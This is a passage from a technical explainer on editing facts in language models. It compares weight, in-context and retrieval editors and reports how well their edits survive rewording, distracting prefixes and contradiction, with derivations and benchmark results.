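# How well weight edits, in-context edits and retrieval-based edits of facts hold up under rephrasing, distraction and contradiction

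## What a fact edit is and which kinds of editor are compared

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, changes a language model's answer to a particular factual question without retraining the whole model. A model learns its facts from text that ends at some date, so some of them go out of date, and others are wrong from the start. Retraining is expensive, so since about 2020 researchers have built tools, known as editors, that change one fact or a few thousand at a time. With most editors, the model gives the new answer when asked the edited question again. It is much less certain that the new answer survives when someone rewords the question, puts other text in front of it, or contradicts the new answer.

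Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). A fact edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, as in (Eiffel Tower, is located in, New York). Here Paris is the original answer and New York is the new answer. Many experiments use false edits on purpose, because the model cannot have learned the new answer from its training text. Real corrections have the same form. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist of OpenAI and has to be edited to name Jakub Pachocki.

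### Which answers should change

An edit is of little use if it holds for only one exact sentence. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. For an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, the scope includes rewordings ("Where would I find the Eiffel Tower?") and questions whose answer follows from the new fact ("True or false: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris"). The tower's height and the location of the Louvre are outside the scope. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) uses nearly the same example, with the tower moved to Rome. The tower's completion year should not change, and the Champ de Mars, the park beside it, should remain in Paris.

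Three measures follow from this, and *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) gives the usual definitions. Reliability is the share of edited questions that get the new answer. Generalization is the same share for equivalent questions, and locality is the share of unrelated questions whose answers do not change. Locality depends heavily on which unrelated questions are asked. In *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), an editor called SERAC preserved 89.3% of answers about neighbouring subjects (like the Louvre) but only 33.1% of answers to unrelated questions about the edited subject itself (like the height of the tower).

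The boundary of an edit's scope is also hard to draw. If an edit moves the tower to New York, it is unclear whether the world's fair of 1889 should move there too. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that even simple edits are compatible with several possible worlds, with little reason to prefer one over another. They ask where the British prime minister would live if no longer at 10 Downing Street. Robustness tests mostly avoid the problem by checking the edited fact itself, either reworded or placed in a different context.

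### Five kinds of editor

Editors differ most usefully in where they keep the new fact. Three kinds put it in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets.

- **Closed-form weight editors** compute a weight change by solving a least-squares problem, so that the model's internal representation of "Eiffel Tower" leads to New York. ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced, changes one fact at a time. MEMIT extends it to many facts, and AlphaEdit is a later method of the same family.
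- **Fine-tuning editors** train some of the weights further on text stating the new fact. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, report that training on a single example tends to overfit: the model may miss rewordings, and unrelated answers may shift.
- **Meta-learned editors** use a second network, trained beforehand on sample edits, to turn a request into a weight change. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, built an early one. MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, starts from the change that fine-tuning would make and reshapes it.

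The fourth kind, **in-context editing**, leaves the weights unchanged and states the new fact in the prompt, before the question. Its best-known version, IKE, adds worked examples. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three types of example: some repeat the new fact, some apply it to a reworded question, and some show a similar question whose answer should not change.

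**Retrieval and memory editors** keep the new fact in an external store. A retrieval editor holds it as text and adds it to the prompt when a question is relevant. A memory editor sends matching questions to stored values, as GRACE does in *Aging with GRACE* (2022), or to a helper model, as SERAC does. Both kinds of editor have to detect that a question concerns the edit.

These kinds of editor overlap. *AKEW* (2024) includes a run of IKE that keeps all the edits in one memory and retrieves the relevant facts from it, which turns in-context editing into retrieval. VICE, an editor in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) for models that also take images, retrieves the closest stored edit and then determines whether to apply it. A survey, *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024), uses a coarser division, between methods that modify a model's parameters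 and methods that preserve them. The finer division is still useful because each place to put a fact has its own weakness. A fact in the prompt appears alongside whatever else the prompt contains, a fact in the weights is stored with everything else the model learned about Paris, and a fact in a separate store has no effect until a question triggers its retrieval.

### Paraphrase, distractor and conflicting prompt

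Suppose the editor used the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" to make the edit. Experimenters can then test whether the edit holds up under rephrasing, distraction and contradiction.

A **paraphrase** asks for the same fact in other words or another format, such as "In which city would a tourist find the Eiffel Tower?" Huang and colleagues also count yes-or-no and multiple-choice versions as paraphrases. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when a fact had been edited successfully in question form, the model failed to give it in sentence-completion form 70% of the time.

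A **distractor** is text before the question that does not deny the edit, as in "The Eiffel Tower has three levels for visitors and a frame of wrought iron. In which city is the Eiffel Tower?" In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) took distractors from the subject's Wikipedia profile and removed the original answer. In a noisier version, they put the profile of a random other subject before the question. Removing the word "Paris" does not make such text neutral, because a paragraph about Gustave Eiffel and the Seine is full of words that appeared near "Paris" in the training data.

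A **conflicting prompt** denies the edited fact, doubts it or gives another answer: "That is wrong, the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Which city is it in?" Huang and colleagues challenged edited models this way for up to ten turns. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead used whole passages that support a different answer.

For the tower edit, the right response to paraphrases and distractors is clearly New York. The right response to conflicting prompts is less clear. The tower edit is false, so a user who objects is right, and a model that gives way gives the true answer. The OpenAI edit corrects an error, so a model that gives way to a bare "you are wrong" returns to the error. But the person in the post could change again, and the model should then accept the correction from a user who reports the change with evidence.

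Hase and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how researchers specify edits. An edit normally consists of a prompt and a desired answer, with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation, so nothing marks it as more trustworthy than a later objection. They point out that evaluations do not separate cases where a model should accept an update from cases where it should reject a false one. They would even want models to resist some weight changes, such as fine-tuning that removes safety guardrails. A high rate of resistance is therefore evidence of a good editor only when the challenge is false or unsupported. In-context editing makes the problem harder because it relies on the model following the prompt over its training, and the user's denial is also in the prompt.

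### The zsRE and CounterFact datasets

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of edits. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) devised one of them, zsRE, in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* for extracting facts from text by asking questions of it, and De Cao and colleagues turned it into an editing test. According to *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025), the editing version's paraphrases come from back-translation (into another language and back again), and its new answers come from the top-ranked guesses of a small language model, BART-base.

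New answers picked that way can already have a high probability under the model, which makes the edit easy. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be harder. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement that starts with a low probability compared with the true one, two paraphrases, and ten prompts about nearby subjects that share the original answer. For the tower, one of the ten might be about which city the Louvre is in, and the answer should still be Paris after the edit.

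Both datasets have flaws. Ma and colleagues checked a Llama model before any editing and found that it rated the new answer at least as likely as the original in 16.2% of CounterFact cases and 43.3% of zsRE cases. In those cases, the model hardly had an original answer to revert to. Hase and colleagues object to prompts such as the one asking for Tom Hanks's profession, where the dataset accepts only "actor" although he has several professions. They add that nearly all evaluations test edits that replace true answers with false ones, while earlier work found that correcting a model's mistakes is harder. Both datasets are still used, for instance in *MetaKE* (2026).

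### How researchers score an edit

The simplest method is to have the edited model write its answer and check whether the new answer appears in the text. Ma and colleagues do this and separately measure reversion, the share of outputs that contain the original answer. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to New York, the output "The Eiffel Tower is not in New York but in Paris" counts toward both measures, and "London" counts toward neither.

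Meng and colleagues count an edit on CounterFact as successful if the model assigns a higher probability to New York than to Paris. This test is lenient, since a model could assign 3% to New York and 2% to Paris and still write something else.

Gu and colleagues use multiple-choice questions that list the original answer, the new answer and, in one version, an option to be uncertain. When a model gives the new answer to an open question but does not pick it from the list, they call this surface compliance and take it as a sign that the edit never replaced the old memory. That interpretation is debatable, because the list, unlike an open question, shows the model the original answer.

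The remaining method gives the question, the target and the output to a second model, which marks the output right or wrong. This judge allows for differences in wording, but Gu and colleagues warn that its verdicts depend on its instructions and that long outputs bias it. In their results, switching from exact matching to the judge raises AlphaEdit's score from 78.0% to 84.4% but lowers the score of RLEdit, a meta-learned editor, from 72.5% to 58.9%.

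**Teacher forcing** can distort the results more than any of these choices. Language models write in tokens, pieces of text about a word long, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose the new answer is "New York", with one token for each word. Under teacher forcing, the scorer checks whether the model predicts "New" after the question, then supplies "New" itself and checks whether the model predicts "York". A model that would have begun with "Paris" gets the first token wrong, but "York" is easy to predict after "New", so the model gets half marks for an answer it would never have given. The scorer also stops after "York", so nothing the model would have added counts against it.

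Gu and colleagues measured the effect of teacher forcing on scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. AlphaEdit scored 96.2% with teacher forcing and 78.0% without it. The unedited model scored 45.7% with it and 18.1% without it.

### The Mirage of Model Editing

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, made the most thorough study of this inflation. They assembled 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets into a new one, QAEdit, and applied each edit separately to a fresh copy of the model, using only questions that the model had answered wrongly. They then scored the same editors twice. The usual scoring repeats the edited question word for word, uses teacher forcing and gives credit for each matching token. The realistic scoring puts a short instruction before the question, lets the model write until it stops by itself and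 has GPT-4o-mini judge the result. For Llama-2-7b-chat the success rates on the edited questions were:

| Editor | Kind | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | fine-tuning | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| ROME | closed-form | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | closed-form | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | meta-learned | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | memory | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | memory | 98.3% | 1.2% |

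The right-hand column averages 38.5%, compared with roughly 96% in earlier reports. Harder questions explain little of the gap, because it also appears on the older datasets. Averaged over three models, success fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. Under the realistic scoring, paraphrases lowered success only slightly further on zsRE, to 40.0%, but roughly halved it on CounterFact, to 28.3%.

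To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the scoring at a time, on Llama-3-8b and 3,000 of the questions. ROME's score fell from 98.5% to 93.0% when an instruction preceded the question, and then to 85.1% without teacher forcing. It fell further to 78.3% when a judge replaced token matching, and to 55.6% when the model could write past the length of the correct answer.

That last step is the largest. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or continued with something irrelevant or false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one produced the target, "April 1st", and added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". The judge's instructions count a repeated answer as wrong. So part of the shortfall behind the 38.5% comes from models that gave the new fact but did not stop, which is bad for a user but different from reverting to the old fact. GRACE failed differently.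 Putting the instruction "Please answer the question", a very mild distractor, before the question cut its score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing still on.

Sequential editing, in which many edits go into the same model one after another, did far more damage. After 1,000 edits, average success on QAEdit was about 10%. FT-M had the highest success rate, 40.5%, but it preserved at most about a fifth of the answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved all of those answers but got only about 2% of its edits right.

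Yang and colleagues did not test in-context editing and acknowledge that it may do better on such questions, so the 38.5% applies only to the weight and memory editors in the table. Ten months after they criticized measuring reliability token by token, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) still measured it that way.

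## Closed-form weight editors under distracting context

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all change a transformer's feed-forward layers. A transformer keeps a vector called a hidden state for each token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens into each token's hidden state, and a feed-forward layer then processes each hidden state separately. The feed-forward layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a long vector k. The second, W, turns k into an output v = Wk, which the model adds to the hidden state.

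Closed-form editors treat k as a key and v as the value stored under it. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the relevant key is computed at "Tower", the last token of the subject. W maps this key to a value that encodes properties of the tower, including its location. In later layers, attention copies the location to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "Paris".

Meng and colleagues found this position by causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

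A token's representation in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it, so words after the subject cannot change the key. "The Eiffel Tower stands in" produces the same key as the edited prompt. Putting a paragraph about Gustave Eiffel before the question changes the key, and so does calling the tower "the Iron Lady".

### ROME's update

Let the columns of K be the keys of everything the layer already stores, and the columns of V the matching values. ROME assumes that training left W as the best least-squares fit between them. It then looks for a new matrix Ŵ that still fits the old pairs as well as possible but returns exactly the new value v∗ for the edited key k∗:

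minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗

Because W is the best fit without the constraint, it satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The constraint brings in a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and setting the derivative to zero gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ. Therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, with Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

Requiring that Ŵk∗ equal v∗ determines Λ. The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives Rank-One Model Editing its name. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimate their uncentred covariance, C, from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ steers the change toward directions that few stored keys use.

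ROME sets k∗ to the average of the keys at the subject's last token when the subject follows each of 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens. It finds v∗ by gradient descent, searching for a vector that makes "New York" likely when it replaces the layer's output at "Tower", again with random text in front. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats it as a tower. The random texts give ROME some protection against preceding text, but only against short text unrelated to the fact.

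### How much of the edit another key receives

Suppose a question produces a different key, k′. Multiplying Ŵ by k′ gives

Ŵk′ = Wk′ + (v∗ − Wk∗) · (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The layer returns its original output plus a fraction of the edit. When k′ equals k∗, the fraction is 1. In two dimensions, for example, if C is the identity matrix, k∗ = (1, 0) and k′ = (0.6, 0.8), the numerator is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 and the denominator is 1, so the layer adds 60% of the edit for this question. Both keys have length 1, so the loss comes entirely from the difference in direction.

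The old output Wk′ is still there in full. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, make the same point: such an edit adds something that counters the old fact and does not replace it. Whether 60% is enough then depends on the margin. Suppose the model's score for Paris is 5 points above its score for New York, and the full edit shifts the balance by 8. New York wins by 3 at the edited prompt. At k′ the shift is only 4.8, Paris wins by 0.2, and the model reverts. (This treats the layers after the edit as linear, which they are not.)

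A larger edit would help, but it would also affect unrelated subjects more. A shift of 20 points would hold for any fraction above 0.25, but if an unrelated subject's key happened to receive a fraction of 0.3, the edit would push that subject's answer 6 points toward New York.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME's constraint handles one fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, drop the constraint and add the new pairs to the least-squares problem alongside the old ones. If K₀ holds the old keys, K₁ the edited keys and V₁ their new values, the solution must satisfy

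(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

Since WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ already holds, subtracting it leaves

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁ and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ

R is the gap between the values the layer should return after the edits and those it returns now. In practice C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sample text, multiplied by a weight of about 15,000 that sets how strongly MEMIT protects old facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 closes a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 96.7% on edited questions and 89.7% on paraphrases. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored 21.0% and 19.6%.

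The key mismatch remains in MEMIT. For a single edit in one layer, its formula applies the fraction k∗ᵀC₀⁻¹k′ / (1 + k∗ᵀC₀⁻¹k∗) of the requested change to a question with key k′. With the two-dimensional keys above and C₀ the identity, the edited prompt receives 0.5 of the requested change and the question receives 0.3, which is still 60% as much.

AlphaEdit tries to protect old facts completely. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. They keep only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01, which are directions that the sampled keys hardly use, and build from them a projection matrix P. Any change multiplied by P has almost no effect on the sampled keys, because PK₀ ≈ 0. With the old facts protected this way, the term for them drops out of the least-squares problem. A term for the keys of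 earlier edits, Kₚ, takes its place, and the solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

For a first, single edit, this formula gives k′ a share of (k∗ᵀPk′) / (k∗ᵀPk∗) relative to the edited prompt. The only change is that P replaces C⁻¹. If P keeps the first coordinate of the example and deletes the second, the share is again 0.6.

AlphaEdit's advantage is in sequential editing. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, it scored 98.9% on edited prompts and 94.2% on paraphrases, against 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. The test is lenient, since an edit passes if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original one. CounterFact's paraphrases include some distraction. For example, one puts a sentence about someone who met Gandhi in Wardha before a prompt about where the band Anaal Nathrakh began.

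Old facts were far from fully protected, though. Editing lowered the score on questions about neighbouring subjects from 89.5% to 67.9%. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figures and note that the guarantee covers only a fixed sample of keys. They also found that performance held for up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000.

### Reworded subjects, shuffled subjects and long prefixes

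Yan and colleagues measured the fraction directly on Llama-2, using 100 facts from CounterFact. They reworded the subject's name ("Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia"), shuffled the name's tokens, or put unrelated text before the prompt. Rewording and shuffling generally brought the fraction below 0.4, sometimes as low as it was for a random key. With unrelated text, it ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

They then tested how often edits survived by editing one of 400 CounterFact facts at a time in Llama-2-7B. An edit succeeded if the new answer was the model's most probable one. The long prefix was a random 512-token passage from Wikipedia. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they tested R-ROME, a revision of ROME, and EMMET, which extends ROME's exact constraint to batches of facts. In the table, the number after each arrow is the success rate with a repair called Robust Edit Pathway (REP).

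| Editor | Edited prompt | Reworded subject | Shuffled subject | 512-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0% | 62.6% → 75.5% | 13.7% → 28.7% | 89.8% → 91.3% |
| R-ROME | 99.7% | 61.7% → 76.5% | 16.1% → 29.5% | 90.7% → 92.0% |
| EMMET | 99.7% | 60.9% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 42.5% | 83.0% → 88.6% |
| MEMIT | 99.3% | 73.4% → 84.4% | 32.0% → 45.2% | 94.3% → 94.2% |

The shuffled names tell us the least about practical use, since nobody asks about "ia Sloven", and Yan and colleagues include them mainly to show how keys move. Rewording the subject is a fair test, and ROME loses more than a third of its edits under it. With long irrelevant text, it loses only about a tenth, even though the fraction often falls well below 1. The edits evidently have a wide margin, which fits Yan and colleagues' finding that the values ROME writes are much longer vectors than the ones they replace. The margin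 is smaller on zsRE, where ROME succeeded on 92.1% of edited questions, 68.3% with the long prefix and 44.2% with a reworded subject.

REP targets the mismatch directly. It adds a small trained module that moves the keys of reworded or prefixed subjects toward k∗, and a gate that switches the module on only for tokens that seem to need it. The figures in the table are for wordings and prefixes that were not in the module's training data. On Llama-2, REP lowered locality by at most 1.6 points, but on Qwen2-7B it lowered MEMIT's locality from 90.3% to 81.8% and EMMET's from 92.5% to 76.4%.

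A drawback of that kind is hard to avoid, because some unrelated text has keys close to an edited subject's. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia for such text. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended with the name "Kobe". An edit strong enough to apply to every way of naming Jordan may well apply to Kobe Bryant too.

### When the edit spreads to other answers

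Context can also make an edit affect answers it shouldn't. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, edited 1,683 facts in GPT-J, one at a time, and gave it prompts that mentioned the edited subject but asked about something else. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, for instance, the prompt might be "The color of Eiffel Tower is". The unedited model preferred the correct answer to the edit's new answer in 79.7% of such cases, while the edited model did so in 11.9% with ROME and 17.4% with MEMIT.

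In another test, the prompt stated the edited fact before a question about a neighbour, such as the Louvre. The unedited model scored only 62.0%, since a sentence about New York distracts any model, but ROME and MEMIT both lowered the score to about 30%. When the prompt didn't mention the edited subject, ROME barely lowered the score on neighbour questions, from 82.4% to 79.5%.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to attention. In the edited model, some attention heads at the end of the prompt put far too much weight on the subject's last token, where the edit inserts the new value. When they copied the original model's attention weights into ten consecutive layers of the edited model, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 54.0% in one test and 89.6% in the other. The key formula describes a single layer at a single token, so it leaves out this second way context affects the answer.

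### Prefixes related to the fact

Random Wikipedia text is a mild distractor because it is seldom related to the edited fact. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called CHED that uses related text instead. They started from the CounterFact edits and looked up every entity directly linked to the subject, the original answer or the new answer in Wikidata, a public database. From these they chose up to five words of each kind per fact, and GPT-4o mini wrote a sentence of at most 20 words using each one. CHED contains 314,385 sentences covering 21,782 facts.

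One edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. A sentence linked to the subject mentions Magic Johnson, one linked to the original answer mentions FIBA, the international basketball federation, and one linked to the new answer mentions a football league. These sentences don't include the subject or either answer unless the linked word contains one of them. Another set of 326,730 sentences mentions the subject or one of the answers directly, such as one saying that "he" started playing basketball in high school.

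To choose the words, Park and colleagues tested MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without a prefix, MEMIT succeeded on 90.9% of 1,000 CounterFact facts. Common words linked to the original answer lowered success only slightly, to 88.0%, while rare ones lowered it to 72.7%. They then compared six ways of picking words on 5,000 samples and adopted the most damaging one, which picks rare words that are also close in meaning to the answer and lowered MEMIT's success to 69.1%.

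The fall from 90.9% to 69.1% somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the two figures come from different samples and Park and colleagues give no success rate without a prefix for the larger one. Scores on the larger sample were lower in general. Even with sentences linked to the new answer, which ought to help, MEMIT scored 78.1% on that sample, compared with 88.0% on the 1,000 facts. The main experiment allows a fairer comparison because it used each editor to make 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The editors included MEMIT's successors PMET and JEEP and the fine-tuning editor FT-M. CoRE is Park and colleagues' own method.

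| Editor | No prefix | Linked to subject | Linked to new answer | Linked to original answer | Naming original answer | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 90.9% | 82.2% | 88.0% | 72.7% | 46.4% | 34.7% |
| PMET | 79.1% | 65.7% | 76.3% | 57.6% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| JEEP | 73.5% | 65.2% | 72.1% | 56.0% | 35.9% | 41.0% |
| EMMET | 94.2% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 90.5% | 78.0% | 14.7% |
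| FT-M | 73.7% | 67.1% | 65.8% | 63.7% | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| CoRE | 92.4% | 89.0% | 93.2% | 83.1% | 55.4% | 34.8% |

On the same 1,000 facts, a sentence linked to the original answer lowered MEMIT's score by 18.2 points, and a sentence that named the original answer lowered it by 44.5. EMMET's score barely fell, but only because EMMET damaged the model. The edited model kept 14.7% of neighbouring facts, against 48.1% for the unedited model, and its average on five tests of general ability fell from 49.9% to 7.4%. Adding sentences linked to the original answer as a prefix also lowered MEMIT's score on Mistral-7B-Instruct, from 86.5% to 71.0%, and on GPT-J, from 92.8% to 69.3%.

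Under the strict scoring used for these numbers, an edit succeeds only if the new answer appears in the model's next 50 tokens and the original answer does not. After the actor Jalil Lespert's mother tongue was edited from French to Dutch, one model wrote "Dutch" and added that he had a good understanding of French. This counts as a failure, although the edit held. When Park and colleagues checked only 10 tokens, MEMIT's success rate with sentences linked to the original answer was 86.5%, which suggests that many of the failures in the table come from what the model writes after giving the new answer.

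In the 10-token runs, the choice of words also affected MEMIT's success, which rose from 86.5% to 88.2% when a random word replaced the linked one, and to 92.4% with wholly random sentences. Random text also shifts the key at the subject, so attention probably accounts for part of the remaining difference. In the unedited Llama-3, the word linked to the original answer received more attention than any other word in the prefix in 62% of cases, compared with about 21% expected by chance.

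### Prefixes from the user

In the runs described so far, the prefix and the edited prompt formed one continuous text, as if the model had written both. Park and colleagues also put the prefix in the user's turn of a chat and let the model continue the edited prompt in its own turn. Success with sentences linked to the original answer, over 10 tokens, fell as follows:

| Editor | Continuous text | User's turn |
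|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 86.5% | 73.9% |
| PMET | 66.0% | 54.2% |
| JEEP | 62.6% | 56.7% |
| EMMET | 93.1% | 91.1% |
| CoRE | 93.8% | 84.9% |

Park and colleagues suspect that training to satisfy users makes models pay more attention to what users write. But about 5 points of the 12.6-point drop may come from the chat format alone, since random sentences also did more harm in the user's turn, lowering MEMIT from 92.4% to 87.4%. The rest depends on the content, and it makes CHED's main results look optimistic for chatbots, where most distracting text comes from the user.

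### CoRE

CoRE (Context Robust Editing) keeps MEMIT's formula but changes how the editor finds the new value. MEMIT optimizes the value with short texts in front of the prompt that begin with words such as "The", "Therefore" or "Because". These texts have little influence on the fact, so the optimization doesn't expose the value to real interference. CoRE instead uses 15 sentences as prefixes, five containing the subject, five the original answer and five the new answer. It also includes these prefixes in the average that gives the edited key, which should bring that key closer to the ones distracting text produces.

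More varied prefixes create a problem of their own, because the optimization can find a value that works by exploiting details of each prefix. Park and colleagues observed that MEMIT's edits pushed the hidden states for different prefixes further apart than they had been in the original model. CoRE therefore adds a penalty to the optimization:

(λ / LD) · Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states that two different prefixes produce in the same layer. The sum runs over all pairs of prefixes and over L layers after the edited one. D is the length of a hidden state, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero when every prefix produces the same hidden states.

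When the context included sentences linked to the original answer, CoRE's success rate on Llama-3 was 83.1%, compared with 72.7% for MEMIT. This 10.4-point gain recovers 57% of what MEMIT lost. CoRE's varied prefixes account for 7.4 points of the gain, and its penalty accounts for the other 3.0. The recovery was also 57% on Mistral but only 31% on GPT-J. On all three models, general ability was about the same after CoRE as after MEMIT.

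CoRE helped much less when the prefix named the original answer. On Llama-3 it succeeded in 55.4% of those cases and recovered only a fifth of MEMIT's loss, even though its optimization uses sentences that contain the original answer. Those sentences do not include a claim that the edit is wrong, unlike the prompts that Ma and colleagues used to test ROME and MEMIT and that Gu and colleagues used to test AlphaEdit.

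## Fine-tuned and meta-learned edits outside their training prompts

Fine-tuning editors and MEND both start from a gradient. They give the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and compute the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the new answer, "New York". The gradient is the rate at which this loss changes with each weight. Fine-tuning repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual fine-tuning editors, FT-L, FT-M and LoRA, differ in which weights they move and which tokens count toward the loss.

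FT-L trains the feed-forward weights of one layer and computes the loss only at the prompt's last token. Huang and colleagues describe it as raising the probability of all the answer's tokens at that position. If the prompt ends in "of" and the answer is "New York", the model learns to predict both "New" and "York" right after "of", but isn't trained to predict "York" after "New". The version in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* also limits how much any single weight can change, to protect other facts.

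FT-M trains the same weights as FT-L, but with the ordinary loss, computed only on the answer's tokens. It learns to predict "New" after "of" and then "York" after "New". *KLOD* (2026) implements the two editors as settings of one program, EasyEdit, but they perform very differently. In *In-Context Editing* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which used both to make zsRE edits to Llama-2-7b-chat, FT-M succeeded on all the edited questions and FT-L on 43.6%. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) found a similar gap when editing whole passages into Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A loss on the final prediction token alone did over 50% worse than a loss on all the target tokens.

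LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, BA, to each matrix W that it edits. A 4,096 by 4,096 W has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 together have 65,536. LoRA restricts the form of the weight change but not the training loss, which can cover the answer alone or every token of a passage.

### What a gradient step does to a paraphrase

None of these losses includes a paraphrase, so an edit reaches other wordings only as a side effect. The size of that side effect follows from the form of the gradient. At a given token, a weight matrix W turns an input vector u into the output Wu. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The weight in row i and column j affects only output i, in proportion to uⱼ, so its gradient is δᵢuⱼ. The gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product δuᵀ, and a step of size α gives

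W′ = W − αδuᵀ

If another question produces the input u′, the output changes by −αδ(uᵀu′), which is uᵀu′ / uᵀu times the change for the edited prompt. This ratio is ROME's fraction with the covariance matrix C replaced by the identity, so the two-dimensional keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) again give 60%.

ROME makes its change at the subject's last token, whereas the fine-tuning gradient is a sum of outer products over all the tokens that influence the answer. Part of a fine-tuned edit is therefore tied to the prompt's other words, "is located in the city of". That part doesn't carry over to "In which city would a tourist find the Eiffel Tower?", which lacks those words, but it does affect "The Louvre is located in the city of". This can cause fine-tuning both to miss rewordings and to change unrelated answers, the two failures that Mitchell and colleagues found.

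How well a fine-tuned edit holds up also depends on when training stops. Mitchell and colleagues stopped as soon as the new answer became the most probable one, which leaves it almost no margin over other answers at the edited prompt and possibly none at a paraphrase. Further training widens the margin but harms unrelated answers, as a larger ROME edit does.

### How MEND turns a gradient into an edit

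MEND uses a trained network to correct the gradient before applying it. A gradient for a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries, too many for a practical network to take as input. The two factors u and δ have only 20,000 entries together, so MEND works on those:

1. MEND runs the unedited model on the prompt and the new answer, and stores the input u to each editable matrix at each token.
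2. It computes the loss and works backwards through the model to get the matching δ.
3. It joins u and δ into one vector z and passes z through a small network. The output has the same length, and MEND splits it into two new factors, ũ and δ̃.
4. It multiplies the new factors, adds up the products over all tokens and subtracts the sum from the weights: W̃ = W − αΣδ̃ũᵀ. The step size α is also learned, separately for each layer.

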